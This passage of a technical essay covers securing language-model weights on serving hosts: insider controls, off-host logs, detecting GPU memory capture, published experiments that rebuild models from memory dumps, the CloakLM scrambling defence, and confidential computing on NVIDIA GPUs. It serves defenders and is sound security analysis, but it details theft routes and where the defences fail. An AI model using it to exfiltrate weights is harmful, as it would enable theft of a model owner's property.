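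Two people who collude can still defeat the rule, and an approver judges a stated reason without necessarily seeing what the first person does after logging in. Anthropic's standard covers threats from "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process weights, but excludes those from "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. The administrator of a serving host is therefore a sophisticated insider, regardless of technical skill.

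### Logs sent off the machine

Operators record who logged in, which programs started and what access people requested. A log kept only on the serving host is poor evidence after a break-in, because an attacker with administrator rights can alter or delete it. Monitoring software on the host may also give false reports if the attacker controls the kernel, because it gets its information about programs and files from the kernel.

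To keep a host's administrators from altering its records, operators can send each record immediately to a separate system that those administrators do not control. At SL2, RAND requires storage that accepts new records but does not allow edits. At SL4, hardware must enforce this, for instance with a data diode. A data diode is a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so the serving side can add records but has no path back to change old ones.

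Sending records off the host preserves what it reported before the attacker took control, often including the login that began the attack. Later reports from the same host are not trustworthy, so investigators need measurements from other machines. A host that suddenly stops sending records should also trigger an alert.

### Signs that someone has captured memory

A capture may interrupt the service. According to *ptrace(2)*, many debugger functions work only on a stopped program, and stopping the serving program would freeze users' answers partway through. When a model runs across several GPUs, a halt on one soon stalls the others, because they exchange results for every token. Overload and network faults also cause pauses, so a pause alone is weak evidence, but one that coincides with an unexplained administrator login deserves investigation. Operators can measure pauses from outside the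 host, at the machine that distributes requests, so this sign is useful even if the host's logs are unreliable.

Traffic from the GPU to the host is a more specific sign, because after startup normally only the model's results travel in that direction. A machine that generates 10,000 tokens a second and returns each as a 4-byte number sends 40 KB per second. The 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B equal about 40 days of that traffic. But some serving programs also move parts of the KV cache to the host, which can mean tens of gigabytes for one long conversation, so operators have to learn what is normal for their own system before they can set a useful alert. The measurement usually comes from the host, which makes it most useful against an attacker who has not yet taken full control of the host.

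Copied data also stands out if it is written to a serving host's disk, because the host normally writes little besides logs and the new file would be many gigabytes. RAND requires organisations at SL2 either to prevent unauthorised copies of the weights or to search their networks regularly for such copies. These searches also find copies that researchers made for convenience and forgot, which a thief might reach more easily than GPU memory.

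Refused actions can also help operators detect an attack. When a program tries something that lockdown forbids, the kernel logs the program's name and the restricted function. On a machine with no debugging tools and a single job, such a message has few innocent explanations. At SL4, RAND requires every communication in the monitoring logs to match a short list of well-understood behaviours. Anything else raises an alert, and staff either add it to the list or treat it as a breach. This is practical on a serving host, which does the same few things all day, but would produce many false alarms on an office network.

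Operators can also set traps called honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open. Anthropic uses honeypots, although many of RAND's experts thought them ineffective. Colleagues may notice worrying behaviour before any system does. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, in which people had seen such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

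Reading GPU memory can take seconds, so an alert may come only after the thief has copied the data. The thief still has to get the copy out of the building or the cloud account. Responders may be able to prevent this by disconnecting the host from the network, and leaving it switched on may preserve the evidence in memory.

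## From captured memory to a working model: what the experiments show

A thief who copies GPU memory gets billions of numbers, but not yet a working model. Running the model also requires its architecture, the boundaries between the blocks of weights, and the code that calculates with them. Researchers have recovered all of these from the memory of their own machines, but only for models far smaller than the leading ones and often with help a thief might not have.

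### What the raw bytes leave out

Weights in GPU memory carry no labels, so an attacker who copies them must work out where each matrix starts and ends, its shape, and its number format to get a working model. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes up about 33.6 MB at 2 bytes per weight. The same bytes could also be a matrix with 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, two smaller matrices stored one after the other, or twice as many weights in a one-byte format.

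The order of the blocks matters too. A language model passes data through a series of layers, and most layers contain matrices of the same sizes. If someone swaps a matrix from the fifth layer with its counterpart from the twentieth, the calculation still runs, but the answers get worse or turn into nonsense.

The information needed to interpret captured GPU memory is normally in the host's memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann et al., 2024) examined PyTorch and TensorFlow, two popular machine-learning libraries. Both keep records of each tensor's shape and its place in the model on the host, and use GPU memory only for the tensors' values. The paper concluded that nobody could tell from GPU memory alone where one tensor ends and the next begins.

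Jain and colleagues, who designed the CloakLM defence, disagree. They argue that serving programs lay out the weights so regularly that an attacker could infer the boundaries and shapes from the raw bytes. Their experiment does not settle the question, because they assumed an attacker who already knew the architecture, and therefore the size and shape of every matrix. Anyone can look up the architecture of an open model, but the developers of the leading closed models keep many of these details secret. That secrecy may not last, because earlier studies cited by Jain and colleagues inferred architectures from side effects such as patterns of memory access.

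Even with every weight in the right place, a thief still needs software to run the model. Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Zen*, divide a deployed model into four parts:

- the mathematical part: the weights, the types of layer and the connections between them
- the code that carries out each layer's calculation
- a mapping that shows which code belongs to which layer
- the surroundings: the hardware, software libraries and settings that the code relies on.

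GPU memory supplies only the weights from the first part. A language model also needs its tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and back and normally runs on the host. The fourth part is the hardest to recover from memory because some libraries and settings may be missing from the copy, and different versions of the same library may not work together.

### Recovering small models from host and GPU memory

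*AI Psychiatry* presents AiP, a tool for investigators who need to examine a model after an accident or attack. The paper's example is a self-driving car that keeps training its model on the road. If the car misreads a sign and crashes, the investigator needs the version in the car's memory, because the manufacturer's stored copy no longer matches the model that made the mistake.

AiP works from a copy of the host's memory and a copy of GPU memory taken immediately afterwards. It uses the host's records to interpret the numbers from the GPU, then loads the recovered model on another computer.

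The researchers tested five types of model, each under three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow. In all 30 cases, AiP recovered every layer and every weight, and the recovered model scored the same as the original on its test data. The largest model was an image classifier with 94.6 million weights, which would take up less than 0.4 GB at 4 bytes each. Llama 3 8B has about 85 times as many weights.

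Under PyTorch, which vLLM also uses, the recoveries took between 74 seconds and 11 minutes. Under TensorFlow they took between 17 minutes and almost six hours, because its records link the model to its weights less directly and AiP had to discard hundreds of obsolete or damaged entries. Model size affected recovery time much less than the framework did. Under one version of TensorFlow, a model with 2.8 million weights took slightly longer than the one with 94.6 million. Oygenblik and colleagues infer that their method scales well to large models. Their test models were too small to establish this for models with billions of weights, but the results suggest that size is not the main difficulty when the host's records are available.

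The method also worked on models that were still being trained. The researchers trained two models continuously and copied the memory every five minutes, ten times in all. Each recovered model performed exactly as the original had when the copy was made.

The recovered weights made backdoors much easier for investigators to find. The researchers planted backdoors in some models so that a particular mark on a traffic sign would make the model misread the sign. A detection method that relied only on the model's inputs and outputs took around two days and missed every backdoor. A method that used the recovered weights found them all in about an hour and a half.

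AiP needs complete copies of memory and standard versions of the libraries. Special hardware protection may prevent an investigator from making the copies, but the researchers say their tool would work normally on any copy obtained from a protected system. The protection therefore has to keep the attacker from reading the memory.

### Recovering the code as well

AiP did not recover the code for custom layers, which many commercial models include. Zen, a later tool from some of the same researchers, addresses this. The Zen paper describes an investigator who has recovered 9.3 million weights from a drone's memory but cannot run the model because the code for its custom layers is missing. Zen identified the 342 functions that belonged to the model among the 59,054 in the drone's software.

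Zen also relies on developers often starting from open models. It compares the unknown model with a collection of known ones, picks the closest, and uses that model's public code as a base. It then adds the differences it found in memory. This also solves much of the problem of recreating the software environment, because the open model comes with a known set of software libraries.

The experiments covered seven open models and 14 customised versions of them, in which between 3% and 83% of the model code had been changed or added. Zen matched every model to the right base and got all 21 running. By comparison, exporting only the recovered weights and structure to ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, would have been enough for the seven open models but for only one of the 14 customised ones.

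The largest was Llama 3, with 8.0 billion weights, but three features of the test limit what this result means for model theft.

First, Oygenblik and colleagues captured the host's memory, not the GPU's. The machine had a GPU, but their appendix describes the images they gave to Zen as complete copies of CPU memory. The test therefore did not show that anyone could rebuild an 8-billion-parameter model from GPU memory.

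The check on the recovered language models was also fairly loose. For the image models, the researchers compared test scores before and after recovery and found no difference. For the Llama models, they read the output for 100 text samples and judged whether it was reasonable and fitted the context. A model with some damaged weights might pass that test, so passing it does not prove that the copy is exact.

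Finally, the library contained the right base for every model in the test, but a leading developer may use its own architecture and serving software, with no close public equivalent. Zen also depends on the target using Python code and a common machine-learning library. The researchers think they could extend it to other systems, but an entirely new one would first need manual analysis.

Despite these limits, unusual code is not a reliable defence. A thief who controls the host may be able to copy the serving program from its disk and avoid the problem that Zen solves. Operators should therefore protect the serving code and configuration files as well as the weights. According to Oygenblik and colleagues, renaming functions or adding dummy code does little because the model still has to call standard operations that the GPU can run.

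Encrypting the model's files does not stop Zen either, because Zen works on the program after it is loaded into memory. Zen assumes that no hardware memory encryption or similar protection interferes with the capture. Confidential computing can protect the host's memory in this way, so the experiment does not cover systems that use it correctly.

### Rebuilding part of a language model from GPU memory

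Jain and colleagues ran the closest published test of theft from GPU memory. They used NVIDIA L40S cards, which the paper lists with 46 GB of HBM, although the L40S uses GDDR6. They copied the GPU's memory while vLLM was serving a model, then tried to put the weights back in order.

With vLLM's normal memory layout, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of weights in about eight hours. They assumed the attacker knew the full architecture and had at least one prompt with the model's correct output to check a candidate reconstruction against. They chose these assumptions to test their defence against a strong attacker. Someone stealing a secret model could probably get the correct output from the public service, but might not know the architecture.

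The researchers describe the 11 GB as 16 Llama layers, which is less than a complete copy of any model in the study. The smallest model they used, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers and about 16 GB of weights. The experiment shows that reconstructing a substantial part of a small language model is practical, but not how much longer a complete model or a much larger one would take.

The attack also depended on some knowledge of how the program's memory addresses mapped to physical locations. Jain and colleagues say in their description of the threat that attackers outside the serving software lack this information but can infer it from the regular layout. When they describe the experiment, however, they say the attack assumes access to meaningful information about the mapping. It remains unclear how much an attacker could achieve with no such information.

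### How CloakLM scrambles the weights

CloakLM makes a copy harder to interpret by removing the regular layout. It combines three measures and takes about 300 lines of code in PyTorch and vLLM.

CloakLM's first technique changes the order in which the layers enter GPU memory. Normally the serving program loads them from first to last, at steadily increasing addresses. CloakLM chooses a random order before any weights cross the connection from the host, so someone watching that connection never sees the normal sequence.

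The second scatters each tensor across physical memory. The GPU manages its memory in pages, here 2 MB blocks, and usually puts a tensor's pages next to each other. CloakLM moves them to random locations and updates the address translation, so the serving program still finds its weights at the same addresses. Similarly, a library could shelve its books at random, and readers could still find them if the catalogue was kept up to date.

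The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly. A 64 MB block fills 32 pages, and 32 pages have 32! possible orders, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵. In the normal layout, most neighbouring pages are already in the right order, so an attacker has far fewer pieces to arrange. The following results from Jain and colleagues show how thoroughly CloakLM breaks up the layout:

| Model | GPUs | Address ranges in contiguous memory, normally | The same, with CloakLM | Time to scramble |
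|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 91.41% | 2.38% | 1.58 s |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1 | 95.57% | 1.57% | 1.61 s |
| Qwen 3 14B | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.81 s |
| Qwen 3 30B (mixture of experts) | 2 | Not reported | Not reported | 2.95 s |

The third measure fills the PCIe connection between host and GPU with harmless extra traffic. This obscures the real transfers and leaves less capacity for anyone copying memory over it. The time to copy 48 GB rose from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes.

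With the weights scrambled, Jain and colleagues could not rebuild even 64 MB in the eight hours that had been enough for 11 GB. The difference is large, but it falls far short of their goal for CloakLM, which is to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model. Training a leading model takes months on large clusters, and a state could spend far longer than eight hours on a stolen copy. The researchers also tested only one method of reconstructing a memory dump, and accept that determined attackers may find ways around the defence.

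CloakLM caused no measured slowdown in processing prompts or generating tokens, because the GPU reads the weights in such large amounts that their physical order hardly matters. Starting the model takes longer, mainly because of the extra PCIe traffic. The added time was 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model, 16.1 for the 14-billion one and 35.5 for the 30-billion one, or a little over one second per billion parameters.

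Scrambling once at startup is enough against an attacker who copies the memory once. If the attacker can keep reading the memory, operators can repeat the scrambling while the model runs, though each repetition briefly interrupts processing. Performance stayed stable with scrambling about once every 1,000 to 1,500 processing steps and fell when it was more frequent.

If CloakLM keeps the PCIe connection busy all the time, its extra traffic also makes a memory capture harder to detect, because the unusual flow of data from the GPU to the host stands out less. An operator who relies on the traffic alarm described in the previous section would need to separate the deliberate traffic from the rest, or use only the two scrambling measures. The delay helps little if the weights stay in memory for weeks and nobody notices the copying.

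### Why scrambling does not stop a compromised host

The GPU has to find the right weights for every calculation, so the machine must keep an accurate record of where they are. CloakLM hides the weights from someone who has the memory's contents but not this record. But an attacker who controls the host's operating system or hypervisor can get the record, or change the software that uses it.

Jain and colleagues therefore exclude such attackers, along with anyone who can read the address translation or alter the programs running on the GPU. This leaves out the administrators, host intruders and cloud operators who are the main threat in this attack chain.

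CloakLM could still be useful as an extra layer of defense against someone with physical equipment or limited access from another machine. Before relying on it, an operator should check whether such an attacker could obtain the address translation along with the weights. The published tests do not cover that case.

### The earlier attacks behind CloakLM

Jain and colleagues build their case on two earlier attacks, and their account of one is more accurate than their account of the other.

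The first, *Hermes Attack* (2020), stole neural networks by observing the traffic between host and GPU. The researchers described it as the first attack to steal whole models, tested it on three NVIDIA GPU platforms, and reported that the stolen models were as accurate as the originals. This agrees with the CloakLM account, but CloakLM's statement that the traffic alone is enough plays down the preparation. The Hermes researchers had to do extensive reverse engineering before they could interpret the traffic.

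Jain and colleagues lacked the hardware to repeat the attack, so they recorded transfers from inside PyTorch and NVIDIA's software, then used a simulation to produce the traffic that a physical device would have captured. From this they rebuilt a small image classifier exactly. When they changed the loading order, the accuracy of the stolen classifier fell from about 0.9 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing between its two classes. The test supports the defence for a small network under simulated conditions, but provides little evidence about large language models.

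For such models, the full set of weights crosses the PCIe connection only when the machine loads them, so the attacker's equipment must be in place at that moment. Confidential computing encrypts the connection, which protects the data during loading as well.

Jain and colleagues call the second attack TunnelS and describe a separate machine with a modified driver that copies another machine's GPU memory at high speed through unused PCIe capacity. The paper they cite, *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023), instead examines the GPU's translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recently used address translations.

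Zhang and colleagues found a flaw in Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU among several customers. The partitions shared the last level of the TLB, although NVIDIA said MIG separated the whole memory system. Two programs in different partitions could use the shared TLB to communicate secretly, one by creating delays and the other by measuring them. On a commercial cloud service, the researchers sent up to 31,000 bits per second with about 99.8% accuracy. At that rate, sending the 140 GB of weights in Llama 3 70B would take about 14 months. The attacker would also need a program inside the victim's partition to send them.

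Zhang and colleagues copied GPU memory to study address translation, using a tool they built on NVIDIA's driver. The tool requires control of the driver on the machine whose memory it copies. The paper's abstract and list of contributions don't mention stealing model weights or copying another machine's GPU memory over PCIe. The team also developed a fix that blocked the secret channel, and reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022.

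CloakLM's 11 GB result still holds, because it concerns what someone can do with a copy of GPU memory, however they got it. But the cited paper does not show that an outsider can get such a copy without controlling the host. If the attacker does need that control, scrambling will not stop them.

### Models split across many GPUs

The published reconstructions involve much smaller models than those leading developers most want to protect. A trillion-parameter model, at 2,000 GB, is about 180 times as large as the largest part that Jain and colleagues rebuilt.

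Operators usually combine two methods to split such a model across many GPUs. Tensor parallelism cuts each large matrix into slices and gives each GPU one slice. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, a different set of layers. Tensor parallelism across eight GPUs splits a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 weights into eight slices of 8,192 by 1,024. Someone who copies one GPU's memory gets an eighth of every matrix, which can't run as a smaller model, and even seven of the eight slices leave a gap in every matrix.

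Splitting therefore helps most against an attacker who can reach only one GPU. An administrator of a server with eight GPUs can normally reach all eight. If the model also spans several servers, the attacker needs access to each of them, though not at the same time. An operator could make this harder by assigning the servers to different administrators, but only if no single administrator can collect every slice from the different copies of the model that the operator runs.

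The thief also has to work out which slice came from which GPU and how the slices fit together. Mixture-of-experts models add more blocks of identical size, and some serving programs rearrange or quantize the weights to speed up calculation. These complications are serious for someone who has only the raw bytes, but less so for someone who controls the host, because the serving software needs the same information to run the model and stores it there.

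No one appears to have publicly demonstrated rebuilding a leading model, or any model split across several GPUs, from captured memory. The CloakLM tests on two GPUs measured the defence's overhead, not whether an attacker could put the model's slices back together. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues left recovering a working model from the leaked weights to future work.

The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that the theft is impractical, because academic researchers lack access to the leading closed models and intelligence services do not publish their methods. The experiments also suggest that the difficulty depends less on a model's size than on whether the attacker can use information from the host. Defenders should therefore assume that a capable attacker with full control of every host could turn the captured weights into a usable model, given enough hardware to run it.

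Newer serving software may also make weights available to more than one program. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that keeps the weights in GPU memory when the serving program crashes. Replacement programs can attach to the same weights without reloading them. In tests on four models, the service recovered in under seven seconds, 13 to 29 times faster than with an ordinary restart.

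This is a sensible way to avoid interruptions, but it affects security in two ways. Stopping the serving program no longer guarantees that the weights have left GPU memory, so an operator clearing a machine before maintenance has to remove them explicitly and check that they are gone. The service that lets new programs attach to the weights also needs strict access rules, because any program it accepts can read the model.

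## Confidential computing: keeping the operator of the machine from reading the weights

The software defences described so far fail against whoever controls the layer beneath them. Confidential computing moves the protection into the processor and the GPU. The operator still powers and starts the machine and assigns the hardware, but the chips keep the operator from reading the data they process.

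NVIDIA introduced the feature with the H100, a GPU from its Hopper generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates early access to July 2023 and the announcement of general access to April 2024, around the time RAND judged the technology too immature for production. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300 data-centre GPUs and the RTX PRO 6000, which also comes in a server edition.

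### The protected areas and the connection between them

On the host, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP let the processor run confidential virtual machines with encrypted memory. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues pieced together how NVIDIA's system works from patents, open driver code and experiments on an H100. They explain that each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key, and that circuits in the processor encrypt data on its way to memory and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor can copy this memory but gets only encrypted data.

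The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. Its computing units can read the weights there at full speed, while a hardware firewall blocks requests from the host.

The operator can still access the PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU, so the system treats it as untrusted and encrypts the weights, commands and results that cross it.

### How the machine reaches a trustworthy state

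Protection begins when the host switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware then wipes the memory and sets up the firewall before opening the PCIe connection. Each piece of firmware runs only after an earlier one has checked its digital signature from NVIDIA, and the first check relies on code built into the chip.

NVIDIA also burns a unique secret into every GPU during manufacture. The GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports. A measurement here is a cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if any bit of the firmware changes.

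Next, the GPU and the driver inside the confidential virtual machine use a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a shared secret over a connection that others can watch. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret so that different parts of the GPU and different directions of traffic use separate keys.

Attestation then establishes what is running. The processor signs a measurement of the software loaded into the virtual machine at launch. The GPU signs a report with 64 records covering its firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues followed the check of the GPU report:

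1. A verifier program in the virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates that links the GPU's signing key to NVIDIA.
2. It replaces the last certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
4. It checks the signature on the report and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

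A check of the machine protects the weights only if access to them depends on the result. The driver refuses work until the GPU is marked as ready, but users can set that mark by hand, according to release notes for the software (NVIDIA, 2025). The owner can enforce the check by keeping the decryption key elsewhere and releasing it only after checking both reports, so that a machine that fails never holds readable weights. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* also describes releasing the key only after the check.

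Once the virtual machine has the key, it can decrypt the weights in its own memory and send them to the GPU. The GPU cannot read that memory directly, so the driver encrypts the data again with a session key and places it in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary host memory that both sides can reach. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Both sides also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so a recorded message fails if someone resends it. The encryption method is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

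The firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and restricts its access to the control registers, small storage locations that hold the GPU's settings and status. Gu and colleagues tested the register restrictions on an H100 by making about 4.2 million reads from the host in ordinary mode and again in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of reads returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 0.02% (1,042 locations) in confidential mode. NVIDIA leaves some registers open for managing the GPU but has not published what all of them do, so the researchers could not confirm that every one is harmless.

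### An example: releasing a key to a rented server

Suppose a company wants to run a secret model with 70 billion parameters, or 140 GB of weights, on a rented server with one B200. The weights fit in the 183 GB of usable memory that Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report for this GPU. A sound arrangement could work as follows:

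1. The company builds a virtual machine image that contains the serving program but no debugger and no way to log in. It records the image's measurement.
2. It encrypts the weights and uploads them with the image. The key stays in a key service on the company's own premises.
3. The cloud operator starts the image as a confidential virtual machine and assigns it the B200 in confidential mode.
4. The key service sends the virtual machine a new random number. The reports that come back must include it, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
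5. The key service checks that the processor is genuine, that the image's measurement matches the recorded one, and that the GPU runs approved firmware in full confidential mode.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the model key so that only this virtual machine can open it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU through the bounce buffer.

Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a B200 at about 10 GB per second in one test and 3.5 GB per second in another. Without confidential computing, the rate was 51.6 GB per second. Copying 140 GB would therefore take between 14 and 40 seconds instead of about three. This delay occurs only when the company loads the model.

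If the operator adds a debugger to the image before starting it, the image's measurement changes and the key service refuses to release the decryption key. The operator still has the encrypted file and a running virtual machine, but the machine can't decrypt the file.

### What happens to the administrator, debugger and dump routes

Confidential computing protects the weights much better against the operator's staff. A host administrator no longer controls the GPU driver, because it runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Replacing the host's kernel or hypervisor does not help the administrator, since neither has the keys. An intruder who takes over the host faces the same limits.

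A dump of host memory contains the virtual machine's memory only in encrypted form. This includes any weight files that the virtual machine has decrypted and holds in its page cache. The data in the bounce buffer is also encrypted. The firewall blocks requests to dump the GPU's protected memory.

Confidential computing also closes hardware debugging routes. Servers usually have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU gives it only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips, and the performance counters that could reveal what a program is doing.

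NVIDIA offers a developer-tools mode that reopens the performance counters so engineers can diagnose slow programs. In this mode the GPU enters the ready state without waiting for attestation. NVIDIA states that attestation will then fail, so a properly configured key service will not release the key. A company that starts its model without checking the attestation report could fail to notice that this mode is on.

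Confidential computing keeps out the cloud company's staff, but anyone with administrator rights inside the virtual machine, including the model owner's staff, can still read everything. Crash dumps taken inside the virtual machine are also readable. The model owner therefore still needs debugging restrictions, two-person approval and separate roles there. Attestation makes some of these controls easier to enforce. If the restrictions are part of the measured image, removing them changes the measurement, and any machine started without them gets no key.

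Confidential computing also doesn't stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the serving program, because that program can read the weights even when the hardware hides them from the host.

NVIDIA's current confidential modes assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine, so no other customer can run a program on the same GPU. This removes co-tenants' main route of attack, since the Rowhammer attacks described earlier require running such a program.

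### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Two sources disagree about whether confidential computing encrypts the weights in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that it controls access to HBM but leaves the contents unencrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory on Blackwell.

NVIDIA states in its introduction to confidential computing on the H100, a Hopper GPU, that the memory in the GPU's package "is not encrypted" and that the GPU computes on readable data there. Gu and colleagues also explain that code and data must be readable in GPU memory while the GPU uses them.

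Whether a Blackwell GPU encrypts its memory traffic depends on the product. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The notes don't mention this encryption for the B200. The difference makes sense because the RTX PRO 6000's memory is outside the GPU's package, where someone could more easily attach equipment to the wiring.

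Asad and Grunseid's technical description also counts against their broader claim. Their list of what the B200 system encrypts includes copies over PCIe, commands to the GPU and traffic between GPUs, but not GPU memory. They were studying speed, so they did not audit any security property. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions keys that encrypt virtual machine and GPU "memories", which suggests that GPU memory is encrypted. But the paper also covers the H100, whose memory NVIDIA says is not encrypted, so the wording is too imprecise to settle the question.

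| GPU | Generation | Protection of GPU memory | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | Access control, no encryption | Not encrypted |
| B200 | Blackwell | Access control; encryption not established | Encrypted in multi-GPU mode |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Blackwell | Access control, plus encrypted traffic to external memory | One GPU per virtual machine in the 2025 release |

Jain and colleagues are therefore right about the H100 and probably right about the B200. The distinction hardly matters for an administrator or a compromised hypervisor, because the firewall blocks the request either way. But someone who can bypass the firewall or read the memory hardware directly would get readable weights from an H100.

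### What the owner still has to trust

NVIDIA makes the GPU, signs its firmware, issues its certificates, publishes the reference measurements and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. The owner of the weights can check attestation reports on its own premises, but the reference measurements still come from NVIDIA, and a local copy of the revocation list may be out of date. Anyone able to sign malicious firmware in NVIDIA's name and add its measurements to the reference set could make a compromised GPU pass every check. Intel or AMD holds a similar position for the processor.

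NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but most of the components that provide the protection are closed to outside inspection. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two security processors on the GPU performs some tasks, because NVIDIA's talks and patents are inconsistent on this point. They also could not see how CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, protects the weights in transit. They observed it requesting the right encryption keys and inferred the rest.

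The researchers found that, on the routes they could observe, the system encrypts the main contents but leaves some surrounding information readable. On the channel that carries driver commands, for example, the host can see when a command is waiting and how far the GPU has got. The host can also change the markers that track the queue, which might cause the GPU to repeat or skip a command. The duration of larger transfers partly reveals their size. When the GPU finishes wiping memory, it sends an unprotected completion signal that an attacker might interfere with.

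None of these experiments recovered any weights. They suggest a hostile operator could learn something about what the GPU is doing and perhaps disturb it. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the remaining information and making transfer times less revealing. They tested one H100 with two driver versions, so their results do not show how later drivers or Blackwell GPUs behave.

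The owner must also trust the code inside the virtual machine. A measurement identifies that code exactly but does not show that it is safe, just as a signature on a driver does not rule out flaws. If the owner approves an image with a hidden back door, the reports from that image will still be valid.

The key service also becomes an attractive target. Someone who can add a measurement to its approved list can get the key released to their own image. The owner should require two people to approve changes to the list and deny server administrators access to it.

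### Attacks on the processor, and what they mean for attestation

The GPU's protection depends on the confidential virtual machine, because the driver there holds the session keys. Gu and colleagues cite eight studies of security flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four of flaws in Intel's TDX. One of these studies, *BadRAM* (2025), concerns memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory. Processor makers fix such flaws by updating firmware and the processor's internal code. The owner of the weights benefits only if the key service rejects reports from machines without the update.

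Physical attacks can also undermine attestation. A signed report proves that the signer has a particular key, but it shows that the hardware is intact only if that key has never left the chip. An attacker who used special equipment to extract a processor's signing key could write a report that describes a protected virtual machine while running an ordinary one. The key service would verify the signature and release the model key.

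A genuine GPU would not reveal the deception by itself, because it sets up its encrypted session with whichever driver contacts it, which in this case would be the attacker's. The two reports therefore have to be tied to each other and to a machine the owner has reason to trust.

NVIDIA responds to this class of attack by limiting what it promises. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the design covers "basic physical attacks", such as inserting a device into the PCIe or host memory connection to record traffic, but not sophisticated physical attacks. As an example of the latter, Gu and colleagues describe opening the chip's package to probe the HBM, which they note has a high chance of destroying the chip.

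Owners can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from individual machines they have registered, in buildings with guards, cameras and controlled access. A key extracted from an unregistered server would then be useless. Confidential computing and physical security complement each other, because guards cannot stop a remote intruder and encryption may not stop someone who has weeks alone with the hardware.

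### The cost in speed

Published figures for the slowdown range from almost nothing to more than a third. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work that put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20%, and argue that this discourages operators whose services need quick answers. Asad and Grunseid report a loss of 1 to 3% for well-configured serving on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and NVIDIA sells the hardware, so both sources of the low figures have an interest in them. The benchmark's method is still careful, since each comparison used the same server, GPUs and disks and changed only the confidential mode.

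| Hardware | Workload | Loss of output, or added time for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B on standard SGLang, 16 to 64 simultaneous requests | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B on modified SGLang, ten input and output lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
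| 8 B200s | Training a 41-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format | 13% |
| HGX B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B on SGLang, various loads | 1.0–7.5% |

The last row comes from NVIDIA and the others from Asad and Grunseid. MiniMax-M2.7 is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters. The tests in its rows used prompts of 1,024 tokens and 32 simultaneous requests.

The GPU's calculations themselves hardly slow down, because the weights are already readable in its memory. Much of the cost comes from giving the GPU instructions. Each instruction took 3.45 microseconds to submit in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of about 12 microseconds. When vLLM ran a 9-billion-parameter model, it submitted about 185 instructions for each step:

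185 × 12.3 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

This matches the measured increase of about 50%, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds per step. Serving programs can avoid most of the slowdown by recording many instructions once and submitting them together. In a simplified test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Standard SGLang normally copies each new token to the host while the GPU starts on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. The modified version hands the copying to a separate worker, so the GPU can continue.

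When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software cannot remove. Processing a prompt creates much more of this traffic than generating each output token. The overhead is therefore proportionally greatest for short answers to long prompts, since long answers spread it over more tokens. Training has higher overhead because the GPUs exchange data constantly.

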